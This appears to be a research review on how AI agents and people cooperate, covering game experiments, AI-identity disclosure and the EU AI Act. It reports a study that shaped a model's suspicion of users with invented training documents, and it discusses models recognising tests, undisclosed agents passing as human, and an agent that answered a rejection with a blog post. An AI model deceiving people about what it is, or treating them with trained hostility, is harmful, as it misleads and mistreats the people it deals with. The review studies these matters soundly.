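People favour their own group even when a coin toss created it. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested whether AI agents do too. They randomly assigned 64 agents to two groups and had each agent divide points between two others by choosing one of 13 options. Option 7 was the even split, and lower numbers favoured the first recipient. In the version where one side's gain equalled the other's loss, agents chose option 6.8 on average when both recipients were in their own group, and 4.2 when only one was. Option 4 gives 15 points to the member of the agent's own group and 9 to the outsider, instead of 12 each. The agents gained nothing themselves from this bias, which grew as they kept playing.

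The bias disappeared when Wang and colleagues told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. The average choice was then 6.7, not statistically distinguishable from choices within groups, and two other trade-offs between one side's gains and the other's losses gave the same result. Wang and colleagues think the models have learned group bias from human text, along with a separate norm of fairness towards people that suppresses the bias.

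If so, agents don't apply a matching penalty to people, since these agents treated supposed humans more fairly than they treated agents from another group. But the humans existed only in the agents' instructions, and the norm can help only when an agent thinks it is dealing with a person. Online, agents may be as unsure whether they are dealing with a person as people are.

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, showed that a model's treatment of people can also depend on how its training text describes them. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented news articles, reports and forum threads about how people use AI. Each set of documents covered the same 1,625 scenarios but gave the users different motives. In one set most users wanted to help others, and in another most wanted to exploit them. Each copy then saw a record of ten earlier exchanges and made the first move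 of a trust game, in which it could send any whole number of dollars up to 10. The table shows the average amount sent.

| Who decides how much to return | Record | Copy that read about helpful users | Copy that read about exploitative users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Generous | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| A user of AI assistants | Generous | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| A random device | Generous | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| A person | Exploitative | $4.3 | $0.1 |
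| A random device | Exploitative | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The second copy sent an average of 8 cents to a person with an exploitative record, but over seven dollars when a random device with the same record decided the return. This suggests it was reacting to people, and to AI users in particular, rather than only to poor odds. It also saw bad intentions behind 78 per cent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 per cent for the other copies. In a simulation of a shared resource, all 15 groups made up of one such agent and four ordinary ones used up the resource within a year. When an agent trained on helpful users took its place, 14 of 15 groups lasted.

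The effects varied between models. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the tests with the model OLMo, the suspicious copy again sent more to the device than to a person with the same bad record ($3.5 against $1.5), but the copy trained on helpful users sent the device even more. The training texts were also much more one-sided than anything a company is likely to use, although the models' stated beliefs shifted even when hostile documents made up only 1 per cent of the training text.

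These results suggest that training can set an AI agent's prior about people without anyone intending it. Kumar and colleagues point out that companies publish reports on fraud and other misuse of their assistants, and that later models may learn from those reports. The suspicious copy still sent $7.3 to a person who had been generous before, so a good record can overcome much of a bad prior.

### Fairness, forgiveness and moral judgement

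Some of these models' moral habits resemble people's. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can refuse, which leaves both with nothing. In theory, a purely selfish player would accept any positive offer. Zheng, Zhou and Wang cite research in which GPT-4 turned down low offers more often than the theory predicts, as people do.

GPT-4 behaved much less like people when a game called for taking turns. Akata and colleagues tested it on a game in which two players each prefer a different outing but would rather go together than separately. People often settle into alternating. Against a bot that alternated, GPT-4 kept choosing the outing it preferred, so the pair met only half the time. It could predict the bot's moves but didn't adapt to them. It coordinated better when they asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

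Models also seem to exaggerate human tendencies in moral judgements. Zheng, Zhou and Wang cite a 2025 paper by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. One well-known human bias is to judge causing harm more harshly than allowing equal harm. An agent with a stronger version of this bias might let a shared account run out because stopping the loss would mean taking a smaller sum from one member. The other members would probably consider this negligent, even if the agent's owner saw it as caution.

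Measuring a model's values directly is harder. Saponara and colleagues gave their models a standard test that measures how much weight a person puts on other people's welfare by having them choose between ways of dividing money. The models' scores changed with the prompt and the order of the options, so they don't meet the condition that non-human ethics be stable. The habit of paying an equal share is a better candidate because it persisted through most of the rewording, but it is plainly a human norm, applied without regard to whether it does any good. GPT-4's unforgiving play is similar, since it is a human response to betrayal without the usual willingness to make up. So far, where models' ethics differ from people's, they look more like rigid versions of human rules than like alien values.

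### Why answers, games and real conduct come apart

Huynh and colleagues asked their models, separately from the game, whether paying an equal share or paying nothing would earn more on average. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed. In the game, however, they paid almost the same amount whatever the risk. One possible explanation is that models calculate when asked a question but fall back on a default when asked to act.

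In the trust games, the models' answers about their trust in people were also a misleading guide to what they did. Kumar and colleagues' suspicious copy scored lower than the other trained copies on a questionnaire about trust, yet it sent more money to unfamiliar partners than the original, untrained model did. After a generous record, two trained copies both expected an AI user to return about $15, but one sent more than twice as much as the other.

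In game experiments, researchers pay human participants, who can be assumed to want the money. A model gets a number in a prompt, and nobody has shown that it wants that number to be high. A model that gives up points may be generous, or it may not be playing for points. The sentence Huynh and colleagues added presumably had such a large effect on some models because it specified what to play for.

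An agent's mistakes can also look like values. Three of the eight models in the centipede game passed the comprehension test less than 23 per cent of the time. In the collective-risk game, players had to work out the running total themselves, so some payments into an already full pool could be arithmetic errors.

Real tasks also allow actions that no experimenter listed, such as the matplotlib agent's blog post. Even if the same model had cooperated in a thousand prisoner's dilemmas, that would have been weak evidence of how it would respond to a rejection, because none of those games included anything like a rejection or a blog.

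### Are more toy games worth playing?

Cecilia Elena Tilli argues in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that more experiments with simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma are unlikely to provide useful evidence about advanced AI agents. Such games leave out too much of the real world, while more complex games make it hard to distinguish cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Models also respond strongly to framing, and their training data probably includes the famous games. They may also recognise an artificial game as a test.

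Tilli's most interesting objection is that current agents aren't very strategic. An agent that fails to notice a chance to exploit someone looks just like one that notices and declines. If developers mistake that failure for restraint, they may be reassured by a weakness that the next generation won't have. The pointless payments in the collective-risk game support this worry. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed nearly the same rule whatever the stakes, but it would look like an ideal partner in a summary of success rates.

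Tilli would rather study the properties of agents one at a time. Researchers would find out how a property affects interactions between agents, and separately measure how far a given agent has it. For example, one earlier study found that agents used a shared resource more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everyone did the same. Tilli's list has 27 properties, including whether an agent keeps commitments even when this puts it at a disadvantage, what it assumes about strangers, whether it treats some partners better than others for irrelevant reasons, and how easily others can exploit it. Researchers can test a single property with many tasks, including some that an agent would find hard to recognise as tests.

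The best recent games already do something like this. Wang and colleagues measured whether agents were impartial, and Kumar and colleagues measured what they assumed about strangers. Huynh and colleagues varied the risk, the partners and the instructions separately, and included a case in which neither kindness nor caution could justify paying. The simple rules made it possible to calculate which payments were wasted, which nobody could have done for concessions in a realistic negotiation. A simple game is therefore good at exposing an agent that doesn't respond to its situation, but much less good at showing that an agent will behave well elsewhere.

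Most of the models in these experiments were also much less capable than the best available in late 2026. Huynh and colleagues chose the sort of model companies might run in large numbers, and two of the five ran without extended reasoning. Saponara and colleagues switched reasoning off altogether. More capable agents may follow incentives more closely, which would make them easier to bargain with but also better at spotting chances to exploit others. Huynh and colleagues cite research in which reasoning models contributed less to public goods.

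Researchers who study an agent's properties can miss the one that matters, and the hidden-type view has the same weakness. Tilli accepts this and sees games as a way to find such gaps. If researchers know an agent's properties, they should be able to predict how it will play, so if they predict wrongly, they would know that something is missing from their list.

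## Whether telling people who is an AI helps cooperation

Knowing how AI agents play helps only people who can tell when they are facing one. Disclosure tells them, but the five views differ on whether it improves cooperation. If an unknown AI is one more hidden type, a label rules out many types at once and should lead to better choices. If AI mainly changes how people behave, the label triggers the machine penalty and cooperation falls. Researchers have tested this in three large experiments. In one, disclosure reduced cooperation throughout the game. In another, people treated an AI worse when they knew it was an AI but behaved normally when unsure. In the third, disclosure hurt the bots at first and then helped them.

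### Fifty rounds with one partner

*Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 698 online workers played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a single partner. About half of the partners were people, and the rest were bots running S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes long runs of defection. The researchers told roughly half of the participants the truth about whether their partner was a person or a bot, and lied to the others. This let them separate the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of what participants thought the partner was.

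People cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with bots and 41 per cent with humans. Cooperation between humans declined during the game, whereas cooperation with the S++ bots stayed steady. But telling people that they faced a bot lowered their cooperation by about 10 percentage points. Bots that people took for human therefore got more cooperation than real humans did, but identified bots got less. Identified bots matched humans only after many rounds, because cooperation between humans had fallen by then.

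The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, even after controlling for how often the partner had cooperated so far. People seem to have given a bot less credit than a human for the same moves.

The gap persisted through all fifty rounds, and the bot's design may be partly responsible. S++ starts out aiming for the payoff from mutual cooperation, but it lowers its target when its partner defects and then tries less hard to establish cooperation. The identified bots met more defection, so their targets fell further. People's low expectations may therefore have reduced the bots' efforts to establish cooperation.

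As a remedy, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also told another 190 people that, according to the data, they would do better if they treated the bot like a human. The advice was reasonable, since people who cooperated more with the bots tended to earn more, but it had essentially no effect.

### One decision without feedback

S++ did not represent a specific person, and the American trust-game experiments had left open whether people would treat an AI agent better if it did. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues tested this with 2,905 people in five games (*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, 2025). ChatGPT sometimes decided for a participant, who still received the money. The other participant said in advance what they would do if a human decided and what they would do if ChatGPT did.

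| Decision | When a human decides for the other side | When ChatGPT does |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game: trusts the other player | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: amount returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt: cooperates | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game: picks the most popular option | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game: amount offered, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

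All of these differences were statistically significant. The difference in the amount returned is much smaller than the gap in reciprocation that Karpus and colleagues found in the United States. People may have been kinder because there was a real person behind the AI, but the two experiments also differ in country, year and payoffs. The gap in the stag hunt is about six points, as in the American experiment, where the sample was smaller and too small to distinguish the gap from zero. This gap suggests some distrust as well as a lack of guilt, because nobody gains by defecting against a cooperative partner in that game. Participants also rated ChatGPT as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than humans.

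The distrust was unfounded in this case. ChatGPT always cooperated in the stag hunt, so the 30 per cent of people who defected against it would have earned 5 units instead of 8.

Dvorak and colleagues put the decisions from all the games on a common scale and averaged them. The journal version of the paper calls this average a payoff index, and an earlier version, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), called it a welfare index. When a random draw determined who made the decision, the index was 0.69 towards humans and 0.65 towards ChatGPT. When the other participants could choose, it was 0.71 towards those who decided for themselves and 0.63 towards those who handed the decision to ChatGPT.

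Another group didn't know whether the other participant had delegated the decision. Their index was 0.71, about the same as towards a known human, even though they expected others to delegate and others did so 41 per cent of the time. If they had averaged how they would treat a human and how they would treat ChatGPT, their index would have been about 0.67.

The design of this comparison could exaggerate the harm from disclosure. People who knew who would decide made two choices side by side, while people in the uncertain group made only one. Making both choices together may have encouraged people to treat the two cases differently.

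The index also measures people's behaviour, not their earnings. When Dvorak and colleagues simulated expected payoffs, ChatGPT's involvement raised average earnings in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the ultimatum game, mostly because ChatGPT was generous. It lowered them in the coordination game, where both players had to name the same planet and ChatGPT rarely picked the popular one. The earlier version isolated the effect of people's reactions by matching people's choices with other people's choices. The choices people made when their partner was an AI earned them 6 per cent less than the choices they made when their partner was human.

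Participants delegated slightly more when nobody would find out, with the rate rising from 38 to 41 per cent, or to 42 per cent in the earlier version. They may have expected worse treatment if they delegated openly. But delegating also spared them from writing a justification for their choice, so some probably just wanted less work.

Hidden delegation was hard to detect. Dvorak and colleagues showed pairs of decisions, one by a human and one by ChatGPT, to 647 other people and paid them a bonus for spotting the AI. When these raters saw only the decisions, they beat chance only in the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56 per cent of the time because ChatGPT always cooperated and humans sometimes didn't. In the coordination game, they did worse than chance. ChatGPT tended to justify its decisions in technical language about expected payoffs, so when the raters could also read the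 written justifications, they beat chance in every game except the coordination game. The study used a January 2023 version of ChatGPT, and a current model would probably be harder to spot.

Half of the participants could adapt ChatGPT to their preferences by answering seven questions, such as whether they preferred selfishness or altruism. Their partners knew this but treated ChatGPT no better. This suggests that people may not accept an agent more readily when they know it follows its principal's wishes.

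### A choice of partners

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) describes games with 975 people, some of whom could choose their partners. It comes from a different team than *When Trust Collides*. Each group had five selectors and ten candidates, and in most groups five of the candidates were bots running GPT-4o. In each round, a selector with 10 points met two candidates, asked both the same question and read their replies. The selector then either kept the points or gave them to one candidate, in which case they tripled to 30. Each candidate decided how many of the 30 points to return if selected.

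At the end of each round, the selector saw what both candidates would have returned, then met a new pair. Candidates were anonymous, so they couldn't build personal reputations, but selectors could learn what to expect from candidates in general.

In the first study, the researchers didn't mention bots. The bots returned 19.1 points on average and the human candidates 11.4. The bots' replies were also much longer, at about 120 characters compared with 48. A selector who always chose the longer reply would have picked a bot in 95 per cent of the rounds where one was available. Yet selectors didn't prefer bots, as the first row of the table shows. In the remaining rounds, they kept their points.

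| Condition | Chose a bot | Chose a human |
|---|---|---|
| First study, bots hidden | 41% | 45% |
| Second study, bots labelled, first two rounds | 36% | 53% |
| Second study, bots labelled, last five of ten rounds | 54% | 39% |
| Third study, bots hidden, last nine of 18 rounds | 50% | 41% |

Selectors expected 13.7 points from the hidden bots and 12.8 from humans, a difference of less than one point, when the actual difference was almost eight. They attributed some of the bots' generosity to humans and underestimated the bots. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, a conference paper by Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues on the first two studies, tracks how this misattribution developed. In the first round, selectors expected 11.8 points from humans, who returned 12.9. In the last round, they expected 13.7, but humans returned only 9.7, slightly less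 than selectors would have had if they had kept their points.

Selectors still did better with hidden bots than in all-human groups, because they often chose a generous bot by chance, but they did less well than they could have.

The second study compared hidden bots with labelled ones, and all participants were told that some candidates might be bots. The labels initially made selectors less likely to choose bots, although they expected bots to return at least as much as humans. As selectors saw more returns, they learned how each kind of candidate behaved and began to prefer bots. Based on average returns, this change in their choices would have raised their expected payoff from about 14.5 to 15.8 points a round.

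The human candidates returned less instead of competing by returning more, and this made up for being selected less often. Jiang and colleagues see a social dilemma here, because a candidate who returns more improves the reputation of all humans but bears the whole cost alone.

In the third study, which lasted 18 rounds, selectors again learned to prefer labelled bots. Selectors without labels also learned something, choosing bots more often than humans in the later rounds. But as they chose humans less often, they mostly kept their points, whereas selectors who could see labels switched to bots. Selectors with the least accurate expectations were the most likely to keep their points. Labels still improved selectors' earnings, though by less than in the shorter study.

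### Why the results differ

Dvorak and colleagues gave their participants no feedback, so disclosure could only bring out attitudes people already had. The results from the first two labelled rounds of Jiang and colleagues' second study look similar, and if the study had ended there, it would have been further evidence that disclosure hurts cooperation.

More time isn't enough, though, since 50 rounds didn't help the identified bots in the 2019 experiment. Those participants had one partner throughout, so they couldn't compare a bot with a human or leave a bad partner for a better one. Selectors, by contrast, often saw a bot's return next to a human's and could act on the difference in the next round.

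The effect of telling people who is an AI also depends on how the bots behave. Jiang and colleagues didn't let GPT-4o learn from earlier rounds, so it stayed generous however often selectors had passed it over, and every encounter gave people more evidence that bots were generous. S++, by contrast, adapted to each participant, so people who defected against it early may never have seen how cooperative it could be.

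People could also use the information differently in the two games. Knowing who is a bot helps a selector, who earns more by choosing a generous bot and has no way to exploit it. In the prisoner's dilemma, someone who feels less guilt towards machines can defect once they know their partner is one.

This explanation suggests that disclosure helps when AI agents treat people better than other people do, and when people soon see the results and can choose their partners. It also fits the high cooperation with GPT-5.2 among participants who had talked to it and knew it was an AI. But nobody has yet varied these conditions one at a time, so the explanation is only a plausible hypothesis.

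### If the hidden agents were exploitative

The bots in all three experiments were fairly cooperative. The following claims about exploitative agents are inferences from the misattribution that Jiang and colleagues found, and no experiment in this section tested them.

In the first study, hidden bots returned 7.7 points more than humans, and selectors overestimated humans by 1.4 points. If the error works the same way in the other direction, hidden agents that returned 3.7 points, 7.7 less than humans, would lead selectors to underestimate humans by 1.4 points and expect about 10 from them. Selectors get the same amount by keeping their points, so they would have no reason to trust a human.

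If people can't tell human and AI candidates apart at all, a few exploitative agents are enough to end cooperation. In groups without bots, humans returned about 12 points, only slightly more than the 10 needed to make investing worthwhile. If a share *s* of candidates are hidden agents that return nothing, the average return is 12(1 − *s*), which falls below 10 when *s* is above one sixth. Selectors would then stop investing, even though almost five out of six candidates might be people worth trusting.

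The exploitative agents would benefit in the meantime, because selectors would attribute some of the humans' decency to them. Selectors could also find it harder to recover from this error than from the one in the experiment, where they saw what candidates would have returned even when the selectors kept their points. Outside the laboratory, people who stop trusting strangers usually stop learning which strangers are trustworthy.

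Accurate labels would prevent most of this damage. If five of the ten candidates were exploitative agents labeled as AI, seven out of nine pairs would include at least one human whom the selector could choose. The case for disclosure is therefore stronger when hidden agents are harmful than when they are generous, but people who don't know an agent's goals can't tell which is true.

### When an agent gains by being honest

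Hidden agents can have unexpected effects even if they are meant to make people fairer. In *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents*, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2023) model people who play the ultimatum game and copy those who earn more. Each person has a share they offer and a minimum share they accept. Without artificial agents, both the offers and the minimums shrink to zero. Cimpeanu and Stewart then add artificial agents that are more likely to accept generous offers and that try to offer each person exactly their minimum, so generous people and demanding people both earn more from these agents.

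The population can become fair, remain selfish, or reach a third outcome in which people deal fairly with the artificial agents but refuse to deal with each other. In one of the paper's examples, the agents accept an offer of 25 per cent half the time and an offer of 41 per cent about 83 per cent of the time, and people earn the most from them by offering about 41 per cent. People also earn more by demanding more, so the minimum they accept rises to 50 per cent, the highest the model allows. They then reject every offer from another person, because those offers are only about 41 per cent.

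People might escape this trap quite easily. The analysis considers only small changes in strategy, but anyone who lowered their minimum from 50 to 41 per cent in one step could make deals with everyone else. Still, the model illustrates how, when people can't tell agents from humans, dealing with agents may teach them habits that work badly with other people.

Cimpeanu and Stewart also find that an agent should always reveal that it is artificial if people respond positively to this. If people respond somewhat negatively, disclosure can still benefit the agent, as long as it helps the agent judge more accurately what they will accept. The agent may have reason to stop disclosing as it gets better at judging people without that help, which makes voluntary disclosure unreliable. In a repeated game where players can give up some of their own payoff to give each other a larger benefit, disclosure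 usually made it harder to find a strategy that led people to cooperate.

### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required businesses to tell people when they are interacting with AI, as EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus compliance alert* explains. The article also covers synthetic content, deepfakes, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me*.

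The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. They postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028 but kept the duty to disclose an AI. The law firm Sidley identifies one delay within Article 50, which gives providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-generated audio, images, video and text. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* reports that the disclosure duties for chatbots and deepfakes have no such grace period, and that the European Commission published guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki's *EU AI Act August 2 2026*.

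Labeling an agent as an AI doesn't reveal its goals, as the case of Velvet Vale showed. Dvorak and colleagues argue that transparency rules also need measures that increase public trust, such as rigorous, independent testing.

A labelling rule would also be hard to enforce. Fines can deter a company with a registered office, but the matplotlib agent's principal was anonymous. If only honest operators label their agents, the rule could even hurt people. Suppose a group has five humans who return 12 points, four generous bots that return 19 and one exploitative bot that returns nothing. Without labels, the average candidate returns 13.6. If only the generous bots carry labels, the average unlabelled candidate returns 10. Selectors would then expect to gain nothing by choosing an unlabelled candidate instead of keeping their points, so they would choose the labelled bots. The humans would lose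 partners because the exploitative bot lowered the average for unlabelled candidates.

### Consent

Disclosure can be right even if it reduces cooperation, because people may be entitled to know whom they are dealing with. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that the people who interact with machines must decide whether the machines may hide what they are, because letting anyone else decide would violate those people's autonomy and dignity.

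In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, at least 7 per cent of participants cooperated with a human in the prisoner's dilemma but not with ChatGPT. If these people don't know they are playing ChatGPT, they cooperate when they would otherwise have refused. With that experiment's payoffs, someone who defects against ChatGPT gets 8 and leaves its principal with 1, while mutual cooperation gives each of them 5. Hiding the AI is therefore more efficient, because it raises the total from 9 to 10. But the principal gains 4 while the deceived person loses 3, and that person could reasonably disagree that the outcome is better.

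In the stag hunt, the deceived person benefits, because cooperating with ChatGPT earns 8 instead of 5. If someone defends such deception as being for people's own good, the agent's principal would usually judge whether this is true, and other people can't easily check that judgement if they don't know the agent's goals. Consent also covers more than payoffs, so a subscriber to AIR-L might object to a machine reading private messages even if it never did any harm.

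An agent that asks someone for permission to pass as human reveals that it is a machine. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues conclude that people would have to agree in advance on a general policy that lets machines deceive them in certain circumstances. They compare this policy to the orchestra practice of auditioning musicians out of sight to avoid prejudice, though they concede that the comparison is imperfect. Blind auditions are fairer to the musicians as well as more efficient, but people don't owe fairness to bots.

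A forum could tell its members that some participants may be undisclosed AI agents. In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, people who knew they might face an AI cooperated as much as people who were certain they faced a human, so an announcement might preserve most of the cooperation that deception would. But those participants made single decisions for small sums and never learned the outcomes. Members of a real forum would have more time to become suspicious of each other, and anyone who joined without reading the announcement would not have agreed to interact with undisclosed AI agents.

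## What AI participants do to cooperation among people

When an AI agent joins a forum or a team, the people there still have to cooperate with each other. If they only cooperate less with the agent, the harm is limited to their dealings with it. But if its presence changes what they expect from the whole group, a single agent could affect how everyone behaves.

Harm could spread in this way because most people are conditional cooperators. Suppose each of four people in a repeated public goods game gives 2 tokens, plus 0.8 tokens for every token the other three gave on average in the previous round. Contributions settle at 10 tokens each, because 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10. If the fixed 2 tokens fall to 1.6, contributions settle at 8, a drop five times as large as the initial one. In theory, a single agent can also do a lot of harm or good. If an agent that always gives nothing replaces one of the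 four people, the other three settle at about 4.3 tokens each, whereas an agent that always gives 20 raises them to about 15.7.

### When others may have asked an AI

AI can affect a group even if every member is human. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) had 241 people from the University of Bonn's participant pool play a single round of two games in groups of four. The main comparison is among 161 people who weren't allowed to use AI for their decisions. Of these, 81 knew that the same ban applied to everyone in their group, and 80 knew that some of the others might use AI.

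In the public goods game, each player had 20 tokens, and every token in the common pot paid 0.4 coins to each of the four members. In the weakest-link game, each player divided 20 hours between a private project, which paid 1 coin an hour, and a joint one. The joint project paid everyone 1.6 coins for each hour put in by the member who worked on it least, so any hours above that minimum earned nothing.

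| | Nobody could use AI | Others might use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens contributed | 9.53 | 7.39 |
| Contribution they considered appropriate | 7.26 | 6.47 |
| Contribution they thought others considered appropriate | 8.64 | 6.61 |
| Contribution they expected from others | 7.79 | 7.28 |
| Hours of effort | 12.62 | 10.40 |
| Effort they expected from others | 11.38 | 9.41 |

Contributions were 22 per cent lower and effort 18 per cent lower when others might use AI. The paper reports 29 and 21 per cent because it uses the lower number as the base. In the public goods game, the only belief that changed significantly was what participants thought others considered appropriate. They also felt less close to group members who might use AI, averaging 5 on a scale from 1 to 11, compared with 6.2 in the groups without AI.

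The drop in effort surprised Atella-Suri and Kube, who had predicted that AI would help people see that everyone gains from high effort, and that others would anticipate this. But in a weakest-link game, a little doubt is enough to make high effort unattractive. Suppose a player thinks each of the other three will work all 20 hours with probability *q* and otherwise not at all. Working 20 hours pays 32 coins if all three do the same and nothing if even one doesn't, while keeping the hours pays 20 for certain. Full effort is therefore better only if 32*q*³ is more than 20, so *q* must be above 85.5 per cent.

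Doubt was reasonable, because AI advice depends heavily on the model. Atella-Suri and Kube asked two models for advice on the weakest-link game 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended no effort 81 times, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended full effort 95 times. In the public goods game, ChatGPT recommended giving nothing 95 times. Gemini did so 43 times and recommended giving everything 54 times. Participants who didn't know which model the others might consult, or whether they would follow its advice, had little basis for predicting what the others would do.

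The evidence that AI advice makes the people who receive it selfish is less clear. *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (2024) reports that people contributed more to public goods after human advice than after AI advice. But Atella-Suri and Kube cite research in which both kinds of advice made people more generous. Some participants may therefore have guarded against selfishness that didn't exist.

Most participants remained conditional cooperators, at 73 per cent in groups without AI and 80 per cent in groups where others might use AI. However, participants in the second set of groups matched others' generosity less closely, adding 0.14 tokens less for each extra token the others gave. Their general level of giving was 0.75 tokens higher, which partly offsets this. If both changes applied to the example at the start, contributions would settle at about 8 tokens instead of 10.

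The evidence for the drop in contributions is not strong. Atella-Suri and Kube used a one-sided test, which looks only for a change in the predicted direction, and found a 4.2 per cent probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. A two-sided test would roughly double that figure, taking it above the usual 5 per cent limit. Participants may also have resented a rule that gave others a tool they couldn't use themselves, in which case a calculator might have had the same effect. In a similar experiment by Shen and colleagues (2025), which Atella-Suri and Kube describe, players without an AI adviser saw opponents with an adviser as more competitive and less warm, but overall cooperation didn't change significantly.

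### An AI that talks too much

An AI can also make people cooperate less well by taking up time they would have spent on each other. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes an experiment by Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, in which 33 groups discussed by text whether to send rescuers after a stranded climber. Seventeen groups had three students, and the other 16 had two students and an AI teammate called Clever Lamarr, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

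In all 16 groups that included an AI, it talked the most, but its messages contained less new information than the students' did. Students in these groups picked up less of what their teammates said than students in all-human groups did (scores of 0.065 and 0.098), and their teammates picked up less of what they said (0.068 and 0.099). They also felt they had lower status and belonged less, although the difference in belonging was borderline. Students felt less valued the more the AI talked. Nixon and colleagues found no sign that the gap between the two kinds of group grew over the 18-minute discussion, so it was probably there from the start.

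The comparison is flawed because the all-human groups had three students and the groups with an AI had two. A student with only one human teammate has fewer human messages to respond to, and might have scored lower even if the AI had said nothing. Groups of two students and one very talkative person would have been a better comparison. *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (Graffius, 2026) also points out that the AI had a single fixed persona and that the study had no strong measure of decision quality. The students may have listened to each other less and still made equally good decisions.

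Other research makes the basic pattern more believable. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same university, found that a GPT-4 teammate also tended to dominate discussion while remaining socially detached. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams with an AI member communicated less often and more briefly than all-human teams, although the AI communicated more than the people did.

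A talkative teammate is different from a tool that people consult when they need it. *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026) found that software teams that had adopted AI more widely had less fragmented communication and fewer unhealthy interactions. Adoption wasn't significantly linked to how often people coordinated. Teams that already worked well together may have been quicker to adopt AI, so the findings aren't evidence that AI improved their relations. But they count against the idea that people who work with AI generally stop talking to each other.

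An automated co-worker can do its own job well and still harm a team's performance, so assessing the machine alone can miss the problem. Atella-Suri and Kube cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) in which automated co-workers reduced trust, effort and team performance and caused more coordination failures, even when the machine outperformed the human workers.

### Who gets credit for giving way

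Two drivers who keep meeting on a narrow road can take turns giving way, but only if each notices the other's concessions and feels obliged to return them. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment by Shirado and colleagues (2023) in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles through a repeated coordination task. The researchers varied the automated help the drivers got with braking and steering, and whether the drivers could communicate. Automated steering weakened reciprocity between them.

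One plausible explanation is that automated steering made concessions harder to recognise. If a car swerves by itself, the other driver benefits but has no one to thank. People who exploit a cooperative bot may reason similarly, since they see its cooperation as programmed. Here, though, both participants were human, and the machine mediated their interaction.

The same thing could happen in email or negotiations if people let AI agents write their apologies and offers. The other side learns less about a sender from a generous offer if an agent might have made it by default. Nobody in the driving experiment had reason to suspect the steering system of hidden motives, so reciprocity can decline even when the machine's purpose is clear.

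### When people see only the total

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) provides the best evidence that an AI member makes no difference to cooperation. It analyses the choices of 236 people who played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three people and one bot. Each player had 100 tokens a round, and the researchers multiplied the common pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four. The bot gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's average from the previous round. Some participants believed the fourth player was human and others knew it was an AI, but nobody knew which strategy it followed. After each round, participants saw only the group's total and their own earnings.

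The AI label lowered contributions by an estimated 0.4 tokens, and a statistical test ruled out any effect of 5 tokens or more in either direction. Participants' contributions depended much more on what they and the rest of the group had given before. Afterwards, they played a single prisoner's dilemma with someone they believed was in their group, and the label made no detectable difference in that game either.

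People contributed about the same amounts whether the bot gave everything or nothing, even though each member earned 37.5 fewer tokens a round when it gave nothing. One reason may be that people reacted only weakly to each other. They added 0.14 tokens for each extra token the others had given in the previous round, far less than the 0.8 in the example at the start, so one member's low contributions didn't spread far.

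Another reason may be that nobody could tell how much each member had given. If the other three members gave 120 tokens in total, each might have given 40, or two might have given 60 and the third nothing. A participant who suspected the AI could punish it only by giving less, which would also punish two people who might have done nothing wrong. Mutzner and colleagues think this uncertainty is why the label had so little effect. The uncertainty discourages retaliation, but it also lets an agent free-ride for ten rounds without anyone being able to blame it.

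Mutzner and colleagues hadn't registered the 5-token test in advance, and 19 per cent of participants had doubts about the make-up of their group. The analysis also doesn't account for the three participants in each group influencing each other, so the true margin of error is probably wider. Still, people typically gave about 41 tokens, so a 22 per cent drop like the one in Bonn would have been about 9 tokens, which the experiment would probably have detected.

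Smith also found that knowing an AI was playing did not significantly change how much people contributed in a public goods game. But people tended to free-ride on generous players, including ChatGPT.

These results may depend on people being in the majority. Mutzner and colleagues cite an experiment by Makovi and colleagues (2025) in which participants who believed all their partners were machines cooperated less. Allowing players to punish each other increased cooperation but didn't close the gap. The gap closed only when players could both punish and reward each other.

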